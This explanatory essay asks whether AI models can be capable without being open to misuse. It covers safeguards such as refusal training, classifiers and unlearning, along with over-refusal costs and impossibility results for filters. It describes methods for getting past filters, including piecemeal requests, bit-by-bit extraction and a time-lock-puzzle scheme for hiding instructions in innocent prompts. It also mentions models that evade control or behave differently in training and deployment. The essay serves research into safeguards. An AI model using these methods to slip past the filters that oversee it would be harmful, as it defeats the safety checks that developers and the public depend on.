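# Can an AI model be broadly capable without being broadly open to misuse?

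## What it means to separate general capability from misuse

General-purpose AI models learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Much of what they learn is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner need some of the same chemistry. Developers have tried several ways to block the harmful uses while keeping the legitimate ones. Researchers disagree about how well this can work and what its drawbacks are.

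Computer security offers a clear recent example. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how, in mid-October 2026, a team at OpenAI ran an automated system built on a then-unreleased model against the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and much of the cloud. Within 12 hours, AI agents (models that work through a task step by step, using software tools) had read the code and reported 2,308 possible flaws. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated test machines, and a further group wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in or take control. The run produced a patch and a working exploit for each of 948 distinct flaws, at $1,279 per exploit. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

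The people who maintain Linux can use that output as a list of flaws to fix, but an attacker who got hold of it before the patches went out would have 948 ways to take over a computer. The model and the skill are the same in both cases. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts have seen hacking groups and cybercriminals adopt systems of several cooperating AI agents. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the Linux findings, in November and at first offered it only to selected security customers (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026).

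To separate general capability from misuse, a developer would have to prevent the attacker's use of a model while keeping the maintainer's, and still have an equally general model. General capability is how well a model performs across the wide range of legitimate tasks people bring to it. Misuse capability is how much a model could help someone who wants to cause serious harm, beyond what that person could do without it. Because misuse capability is a difference (often called "uplift"), it depends on who is using the model. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. He reported the flaw. A professional would presumably have gained less from the same models, and a criminal with Otto's skills would have gained as much as he did.

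### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Predicting the text of a virology paper well requires some knowledge of virology, so knowledge builds up in the parameters as a by-product. The developer doesn't enter facts one by one, and there is no simple way to look up where a given fact is stored.

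The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass a check such as running code. This makes the model follow instructions and improves skills like programming. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its underlying knowledge in place.

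Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with tools, filters and user accounts. Some developers instead publish the model's parameters, which makes it "open-weight". Anyone can then modify the model and run it without the filters the developer placed around it.

### What a restriction can act on

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards by technique. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sorts them by whether they apply to the model, its deployment or the decision to release it. Sorting restrictions by what they change is more useful for judging their downsides. A restriction can change the model's outputs, its knowledge, its capabilities or who may use it.

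Refusal training and misuse classifiers change what the model says without removing its capabilities. A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that monitors requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Both methods can cause over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request. Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as a change to surface behaviour, and notes that training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it.

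A developer can change what a model knows by filtering the data, which means removing selected material before pretraining. Another method is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. With either method, a user can still supply the missing knowledge. If the developer kept virology papers out of the training data, someone can paste one into the prompt, and a model with good general reasoning may be able to use it.

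Knowledge and ability need separate treatment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that finding a flaw in software and building an exploit for it are different capabilities, and a model can have the first with very little of the second. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, the newer Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. What a model can do also depends on its surroundings, which a developer can restrict without changing the model's parameters, for example by withholding internet access or confining an agent to a sealed test machine.

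The last option is to leave the model unchanged and restrict who may use it. *Structured access* means offering a model through a controlled interface, with different users allowed different capabilities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that safety systems face a dilemma over dual-use requests because they have no trustworthy information about who is asking and why. Who gets a capability first can also matter a good deal. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that large US technology firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. The study found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

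A single model can be tightly restricted in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is known as fallback. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic restricted what Fable 5 says and who may use Mythos 5, but the two have the same underlying knowledge. In the company's tests, which involved no attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive security tasks. The model still has those skills, though, and anyone who got past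 the classifiers could use them.

In the reverse case, a developer filters virology out of an open-weight model's training data. The model would answer any question from anybody, but its answers on virology would be of little use. Both developers could call their models "restricted", but they would mean almost opposite things by it.

### Perfect separation and a favourable trade-off

"Separating" capability from misuse can mean two things. Perfect separation would mean that nobody can get harmful help from the model and no legitimate user loses anything. A favourable trade-off is a much weaker condition, requiring only that there is much less misuse and that legitimate users lose little.

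Most disputes on this subject depend on whether people mean perfect separation or a favourable trade-off between capability and misuse. One successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) refutes a claim of perfect separation, but we can learn little about the trade-off from it until we know how much effort it took and how many people could repeat it. If a developer shows that attacks have become rare and difficult, that is good evidence of a favourable trade-off but not of perfect separation.

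Developers mostly aim for the weaker condition. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request, so it tries to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues formalize this aim in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. They propose that a developer hire people to attack the safeguards, estimate from the results how much effort evasion takes, and use that estimate in a quantitative model of uplift. They want to show that the remaining risk is low, not that there is none.

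How much misuse a safeguard must prevent for the trade-off to be favourable depends on the harm. Stopping nine in ten fraudulent emails is an achievement, but the same success rate could be far too low for engineered pandemics, where a single successful attempt may be catastrophic.

### The retain-forget trade-off

When researchers restrict what a model knows, they call the subject it is meant to lose the forget domain and everything it is meant to keep the retain domain. The standard measure of the restriction's side effects is the retain-forget trade-off, which is how much the model loses on the retain domain for a given loss on the forget domain.

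Suppose a developer wants a model to lose its virology and can apply an unlearning method at different strengths. The developer tests the model with four-option multiple-choice questions, so that blind guessing scores 25%. These numbers are invented:

| Strength of unlearning | Virology score (forget) | Score on everything else (retain) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Light | 60% | 89.5% |
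| Medium | 40% | 88% |
| Heavy | 30% | 82% |
| Full | 25% | 70% |

Plotted with one score on each axis, the rows form a curve. Lowering the virology score by the first 20 points lowers the score on everything else by half a point, but lowering it by the last 5 takes away another 12. Perfect separation would be 25% on virology and 90% on everything else, which this method never reaches. Medium strength may still be a good tradeoff. Someone could read the table correctly and still conclude that unlearning wrecks the model, by looking only at the bottom row, or that it barely affects the model's other abilities, by looking only at the second.

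A better method improves the whole trade-off curve, so a fair comparison holds one score fixed and looks at the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison while trying to remove biology knowledge from small models trained on English Wikipedia. The goal was a high loss, or error in predicting text, on biology and a low loss on other topics. The paper's technique confines biology knowledge to a set of parameters and then sets them to zero. At any given loss on the other topics, this left the model worse at biology than filtering out the biology articles did. It also slowed training on general knowledge by 6%, so the model needed more computation to reach the same general performance, which a curve of the two losses doesn't show.

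Averages can mislead here as well. The medium setting in the table lowers the retain-domain score by 2 points. That could be a drop of 2 points on every subject, or of 40 points on a twentieth of the questions and none on the rest. If that twentieth covers immunology and vaccine design, the model becomes far less useful to the people whose work is closest to the dangerous material. How the loss is distributed depends on *entanglement*, the degree to which two subjects share representations, parameters or processing inside the network. For this sort of reason, Shilov and colleagues reported results for subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, separately from general knowledge.

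### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

A retain-forget curve doesn't measure how harmful the misuse is, or whether someone could stop it later by other means. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) provides a framework for both. It defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents, and divides it into a sequence called the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities they need, from AI and from elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and other people respond. For example, a developer can limit sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of a real person made without consent, by stopping its image generator from producing any sexual imagery. A social media platform can find and remove the pictures, and a court can punish whoever made them.

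Nearly every such measure also gets in the way of some legitimate use, and this is the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Anderljung and Hazell assess it by multiplying two ratios:

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses.
- The Targetedness Ratio has two factors. One is the share of misuses that the measure catches, divided by the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake. The other is how much the measure reduces the harm of a misuse it catches, divided by how much it reduces the value of a legitimate use it catches. (One sentence in the paper has this ratio upside down; the printed formula, and the rest of the argument, treat a higher number as better.)

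The product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost. In another invented example, a model receives 1,000 legitimate requests, each worth 1 unit, and one malicious request that would do 500 units of harm. A classifier catches 90% of malicious requests and 3% of legitimate ones, and sends them to a weaker model. This fallback halves the harm of a misuse and removes a quarter of the value of a legitimate use. The Value Ratio is 500/1,000 = 0.5 and the Targetedness Ratio is (90/3) × (50/25) = 60, so the classifier prevents 30 units of harm for each unit of value it destroys. The developer would therefore be right to keep it, even though it catches about 33 legitimate requests for every malicious one and users could fairly complain about that. If the malicious request did only 5 units of harm, the product would fall to 0.3, and the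 same classifier would destroy more value than the harm it prevented.

The inputs are the weak point because nobody has a count of attempted misuses, and estimates of catastrophic harm can differ by a factor of a thousand. Anderljung and Hazell list empirical estimates of the tradeoff as future research.

Anderljung and Hazell do expect that restrictions near the start of the chain will tend to be less targeted, though, because little is known at that point. A question about the best ways to hack a particular network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the developer often cannot tell which. Later on there is more evidence, such as what the person produced and what they did with it. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter companion piece, gives the example of a policy that forbids a language model to write anything related to violence. The policy would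 block some harmful text, but also any help in analysing a violent novel. Other things being equal, Anderljung and Hazell would rather society intervened later in the chain.

Anderljung and Hazell still think that restricting capability is sometimes warranted. The case is stronger when the harm is very large, when later measures work badly on their own, and when a reasonably targeted restriction exists. Toxic chemicals meet these conditions fairly well. In 2021 researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxicity, and reversed that setting. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending everyone against a chemical attack is hard, and punishment comes too late for the victims. A developer could put such a program behind an interface that withholds the most toxic results,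 and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for them. Anderljung and Hazell accept that determined people could build their own version, since MegaSyn's makers used public data and software. They still think it is worth reducing the number of people with the capability, but they expect controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, to matter more.

Spear phishing, the use of personalised messages to trick a particular victim, is harder to separate from legitimate use. A fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write one would often refuse to write the other. They suspect that the most effective measures against it are systems that scan incoming mail and flag suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.

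## Theoretical arguments that harmful and harmless uses cannot be fully separated

### The same text can serve both

A fraudulent email that looks just like a marketing email is one case of a more general problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, a model cannot tell misuse from legitimate use because the difference lies outside the text. Their argument has three premises:

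- Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and what for.
- A model has only the information that the user supplies, and the user can leave things out or lie.
- A rule that works from the text alone must treat identical requests identically.

If a criminal and an honest user send the same request, a model that follows a rule based only on the request will either help both or refuse both. Tightening the rule to stop more criminals also means refusing more honest users.

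The malicious part of a phishing email is the attachment or linked web page, which the sender never has to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about propaganda. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking it for accurate news summaries and adding the misleading framing afterwards.

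Their biology example is partly out of date. They wrote that information on how to create pathogens was already on the internet, and that the practical steps were the hard part. Models have since become good at practical questions too. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul cites a study in which frontier models had more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. This makes misuse more dangerous but doesn't weaken the argument, since questions about lab work look much the same whoever asks them. Wybitul uses the term "grey zone" for requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. Some safety systems try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but a malicious user can invent a harmless one.

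Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that a model has no way to check consent, so it can only refuse all intimate imagery or none. They corrected the essay and added that refusing all of it is a worthwhile trade-off that many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A rule that treats harmful and legitimate uses alike may therefore still be a good one if the legitimate use is worth little compared with the harm. Cullen (2024) replied to the essay along these lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way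 don't help.

The context argument also shows only that the text of a request isn't enough to determine what the user intends. The text can still be evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests, 100 of them from attackers. One type of request makes up 5% of what attackers ask for and 0.01% of what everyone else asks for. Refusing it would block 5 malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones, but it would block attackers' requests at 500 times the rate of other people's, and only one in 10,000 legitimate requests would be refused. This factor of 500 is the first part of Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio. For phishing emails the factor is close to 1, so a rule based on the text achieves almost nothing.

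Developers can also get evidence from outside the request, by checking a user's identity or professional credentials, as Wybitul proposes, or by reviewing accounts afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a review is much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at an attack that has already happened. The drawback is that the review comes after the model has helped.

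### A tool that predicts harm can search for it

An argument from drug discovery suggests that it is sometimes impossible to build a model with only harmless skills. To avoid a harm reliably, a system needs some way to rank options by how harmful they are, and the same ranking also identifies the most harmful options. Anyone who controls what the system looks for can therefore use it to find what its designers wanted to avoid.

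In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Ekins and colleagues (2022) tried this with MegaSyn, the program that Anderljung and Hazell use as an example. Urbina and Ekins worked for the company that made it. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about technologies that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The company had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and Urbina and colleagues wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

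MegaSyn generates candidate molecules, and machine-learning models predict each one's biological activity and toxicity. In simplified form, the program searches for molecules with a high value of A − wT, where A is the predicted activity, T is the predicted toxicity and w is a positive weight. The reversal described earlier amounts to making w negative.

The team recognised VX and many other known chemical weapons among the 40,000 resulting molecules by comparing structures with public databases. VX's appearance is less surprising because the team had steered the search towards compounds like it. But the training data did not include these nerve agents, so removing known weapons from the data would not have prevented the result. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said that the run "wasn't any different from something we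 had done before".

These were only predictions, and nobody made or tested the new molecules. A search for extreme scores tends to find the predictor's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so some of the 40,000 may be much less toxic than predicted. An attacker would still have to find out which molecules are highly toxic and then make one. Drug companies face the same work with a list of promising drugs, and they still find such lists useful.

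I think a better reply is that the two users need different things from the ranking. A company designing a drug needs to know whether a candidate is too toxic to pursue, but rarely which of 40,000 candidates is the worst. Most customers would therefore lose very little from the kind of interface Anderljung and Hazell suggest, provided it also kept the scoring rule fixed. Ekins has since recommended a waiting list and a controlled public interface for such tools. But others can build their own version, so one company's restrictions apply only to its own customers.

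For general-purpose models, the argument is strongest against removing knowledge. A model with no knowledge of toxicity couldn't help anyone design a poison, but it also couldn't warn a chemist that a compound was dangerous.

### Harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a problem that would remain even if a filter judged every output correctly. They start from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. They write a forbidden output as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each eᵢ is a part that the filter would permit and S is the structure that joins the parts. A user can request each part in a separate conversation, so the filter judges each one without the others or S and correctly permits it. The user can then join the parts to produce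 the forbidden output.

In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, which no developer could forbid. But someone who asks a model for the letters of a forbidden document, in order, must already have the document. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and I think it is the main weakness of the argument as applied to misuse. The user has to supply S, and the more of the necessary knowledge S contains, the less the model adds. Piecemeal requests therefore help novices much less than people who already understand the whole project and want to save time or fill a gap.

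This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Glukhov and colleagues noted that a user might get the structure from the model too, and that software tools connected to a model might combine the parts without the user's help. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, so a user may need to supply less of the structure. But if an agent does the whole job in one session, the developer has a record of all of it.

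Glukhov and colleagues also prove that even if an output filter permits only two different texts, a user can extract any forbidden text one bit at a time, provided that the model reliably follows complicated instructions and nothing blocks the unusual instructions on the way in. This attack would be very slow in practice. At eight bits per character, a 10,000-character text would take 80,000 separate requests, and any developer that monitored its accounts ought to notice.

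Monitoring across conversations is the natural defence against piecemeal requests. Glukhov and colleagues did not study it in detail, but they expect that it would still be vulnerable. An attacker could also spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests unless the user has suitable credentials, so that the parts become hard to get as well as the whole. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that harmless work requires. In those cases, a developer has to choose between obstructing the harmless work and leaving the parts available.

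### Limits on what a filter can compute

The remaining argument concerns filters that have all the relevant text but can't work out what it means. Glukhov and colleagues give two versions. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how they are written. For any non-trivial property of a program's behavior, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. "Behaves like a virus" is such a property, so no filter can correctly sort every program that a model might write or receive.

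The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows for a filter that classifies most programs correctly and blocks the ones it can't classify. Antivirus software has the same limitation and, though imperfect, has been useful for decades.

The other version of the proof covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a code, to its output. It also assumes that a coded text is forbidden if the recipient can decode it into something forbidden. For any permitted text p and forbidden text q, some reversible code turns q into p, and the user might have the key. A filter that receives only p must therefore forbid it. The same applies to every other text, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. The result no longer holds if the filter also receives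 the user's instructions, since it can then refuse requests to write in code.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that access to the instructions is not always enough to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. In their setup, a developer has a powerful model that it doesn't trust and a weaker filter that accepts or rejects prompts. The developer can query the model while training the filter but can't use the model's internal workings. The filter must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source that produces many different prompts. The filter must also take less compute to run than the model, because otherwise, they argue, the developer could use the filter in place of the model and would have to ask how to align the filter.

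Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The standard construction starts with two large secret primes, p and q, and their product n. The puzzle is to take a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only n must do the squarings one after another. The creator can use p and q to take a shortcut.

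For example, let p = 3, q = 11, n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring r five times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The creator instead calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, finds that 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20, and computes 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves no work with five squarings, but with a billion squarings and primes of realistic size, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications.

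Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the instruction, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random digits.
2. A language model normally writes by making a random choice at each step. The attacker generates an innocent prompt in this way but uses the digits from step 1 in place of random ones. The prompt reads like any other from the same source.
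3. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues extend the result in several ways. Some extensions cover any polynomial-time filter, which roughly means any filter whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

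| Theorem | What the filter does | What the proof assumes | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts or rejects prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| 2 | Accepts or rejects prompts | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse); the attacker and the model share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters |
| 3 | Accepts or rejects prompts | Public-key encryption exists; the model has a public key, which the filter may know | All polynomial-time filters |
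| 4 | Accepts or rejects outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient filters, even ones slower than the model |
| 5 | Edits prompts before the model receives them | A watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive those edits | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

All five theorems are about filters outside the model, not refusal training, unlearning or monitors that read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so safety has to come at least partly from the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude almost the opposite, that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model. The two positions are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor mean defences such as email scanners, which act on what people do with the output. A developer who accepted both arguments would expect only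 modest protection from a prompt filter that uses little compute.

The theorems show only that such a model exists. Theorem 1 applies only if somebody builds a model that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys what it finds, and Theorems 2 and 3 apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues concede that the first model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal over $60 million. They also point to evidence that models sometimes behave differently in training and in use. These are reasons to worry about a model that somebody has sabotaged or that is itself trying to evade control, but they are much weaker reasons to think that a stranger could get harmful help this way from a model whose developer trained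 it in good faith.

Theorem 4 fits misuse even less well. In the proof, a puzzle hidden in the output determines how harmful the output is, and the puzzle would take any practical filter far too long to solve. It would also take a human attacker too long, so the attacker couldn't read the hidden content either. The theorem better describes advice with bad consequences that nobody can foresee than instructions that a criminal can follow.

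The gap in ability between the model and the filter does carry over to ordinary models. If a model understands some obscure code or indirect phrasing and the filter doesn't, users can get requests past the filter without any cryptography. Developers have a reason to leave such a gap, since a larger filter costs more and slows down every reply, but they can narrow it by paying for a better filter. The theorem doesn't show how much better the filter for a normally trained model would need to be.

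### Recent results on the cryptographic assumptions

These proofs depend on certain problems being hard, and in late 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing problems in the theory of computation. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula is true for some values of its variables. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

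Ball and colleagues don't assume this hypothesis, and the new algorithm doesn't undermine what they do assume. Its running time is about 2^(n log log n/√log n), and the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing ones for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of it will beat existing 3-SAT methods in practice.

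A proof that P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, so there could be no one-way functions, public-key encryption or time-lock puzzles of the kind that Ball and colleagues use. The question was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even if P = NP were proved, a lot would depend on how fast the resulting algorithms were, as Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026).

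The results on cryptography itself are more relevant. The squaring puzzle is secure only if nobody can factor n, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the same assumption. A large quantum computer could factor n. More recent time-lock puzzles rely instead on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which researchers hope will resist quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one describes a new quantum attack needing more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Rumours that AI had broken RSA were false.

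Unpublished results may matter more than the four papers. In early December the US National Security Agency urged organisations to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) attributes the warning to findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released. His follow-up, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), relays reports that both companies and Google had made faster progress on breaking encryption than they expected, and had paused that research. Outsiders can't check this, but the advice to change systems suggests that the concern is about older ones such as RSA. If so, the squaring version of Theorem 1 is less well supported than it was in 2025, but the lattice version is probably unaffected.

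Theorem 2 is the hardest to undermine because it needs only one-way functions, a weaker assumption than public-key encryption. If the attacker wants to hide just one harmful prompt, the theorem needs no assumption at all. If one of the assumptions did fail, the proof that depends on it would fail too, but that would not give anyone a working filter. Fortnow similarly notes that results derived from the exponential-time hypothesis may still be true even if the hypothesis is false.

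### Acts that help attackers more than defenders

Perfect separation looks unattainable for any model that is useful in dual-use fields, mainly because the same answer can be harmful or harmless depending on context, and because harmless answers can be combined into something harmful. None of these arguments measures the downsides of partial separation. Each shows that harmful and harmless uses overlap somewhere, but a restriction can still be worthwhile if the overlap is small. The size of the overlap varies greatly from one act to another.

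*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security company Irregular, accepts that any refusal policy will block some legitimate requests and allow some malicious ones, but it also gives ways to tell which requests are more likely to do harm. Software that applies non-standard encryption to much of a file system is probably ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, not a privacy tool. A script that exploits a flaw made public yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most organisations patched years ago, so the balance between attack and defence can change within months even when the code stays the same.

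The difficulty of a technique also matters. Irregular argues that undergraduate-level techniques are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, so refusing to explain them would inconvenience many legitimate users while preventing little misuse. Expert techniques are harder to find, and most people who legitimately need them work for known organisations that can vouch for their staff. Restricting expert help would therefore affect fewer legitimate users and withhold more of the help that attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere. Irregular expects that a developer can reduce the risk significantly while the vast majority of legitimate users notice little. That seems plausible to me, but the company offers no measurements to support it.

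I expect these differences to shrink as attackers adapt. Once a developer refuses requests that look malicious, attackers will send requests that look innocent, and the factor of 500 in my invented example would fall. But disguising requests makes the attacker's work harder. Some requests have no innocent equivalent, so the attacker has to do that part of the work without the model. For others, the attacker gets the answer in separate pieces and must know how to combine them. This may be a minor nuisance for an expert, but it may stop a beginner.

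How reassuring this is depends on who could do the damage. Stopping most unskilled fraudsters prevents a lot of harm even if the skilled ones get through. With engineered pandemics, the people most capable of an attack are also the ones best able to disguise a request or assemble the parts. A developer worried about such attackers would have to restrict more of the grey zone, which would mostly hinder the biologists who work there.

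## What refusal training costs in capability

Refusal training puts the decision to decline inside the model instead of in a filter around it. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjusts the model's parameters to make those refusals more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour answers like those that scored well.

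Refusal training can make a model less useful in two ways. The first is the alignment tax, a loss of skill at unrelated tasks. A network uses the same parameters for many things, so a change that makes refusals more likely may also make it worse at algebra. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The second is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests it has the skill to answer. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model might still solve every equation it could before, yet refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program.

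### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Researchers began to measure the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when it is aligned, when they first turned language models into assistants. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews their findings. Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt to make models behave like a helpful and harmless assistant. Large models lost little capability, although on one word-prediction test the loss did not depend on model size.

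Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give the answers that people preferred, and its scores fell on some public language tests. They greatly reduced the loss by mixing pretraining back in, so that the model kept training on ordinary text while it learned people's preferences. This makes sense if the loss is a form of forgetting, and a later study in Canale's review found that it behaves like forgetting.

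Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, found that similar training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples in the prompt.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of refusal training. Ouyang and Bai also rewarded their models for being helpful, which may be why the larger ones improved. Canale notes that most studies of how such effects change with size compare only two to five model sizes from one family.

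### The safety tax on reasoning models

The question arose again in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight, 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all descended from the same Qwen model, to refuse. In their main model, s1.1-32B, reasoning training had already raised average accuracy from 41% to 63% and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 17% to 60%.

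Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every example has the same reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The examples they took from SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal. They trained all of the model's parameters on each dataset for five passes, then tested the model on 1,000 harmful questions and three reasoning benchmarks: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (multiple-choice science at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

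| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

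Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points but only halved the harmful answers. AIME has just 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 13.3% means 4 correct answers instead of 12, but scores on the two larger tests also fell.

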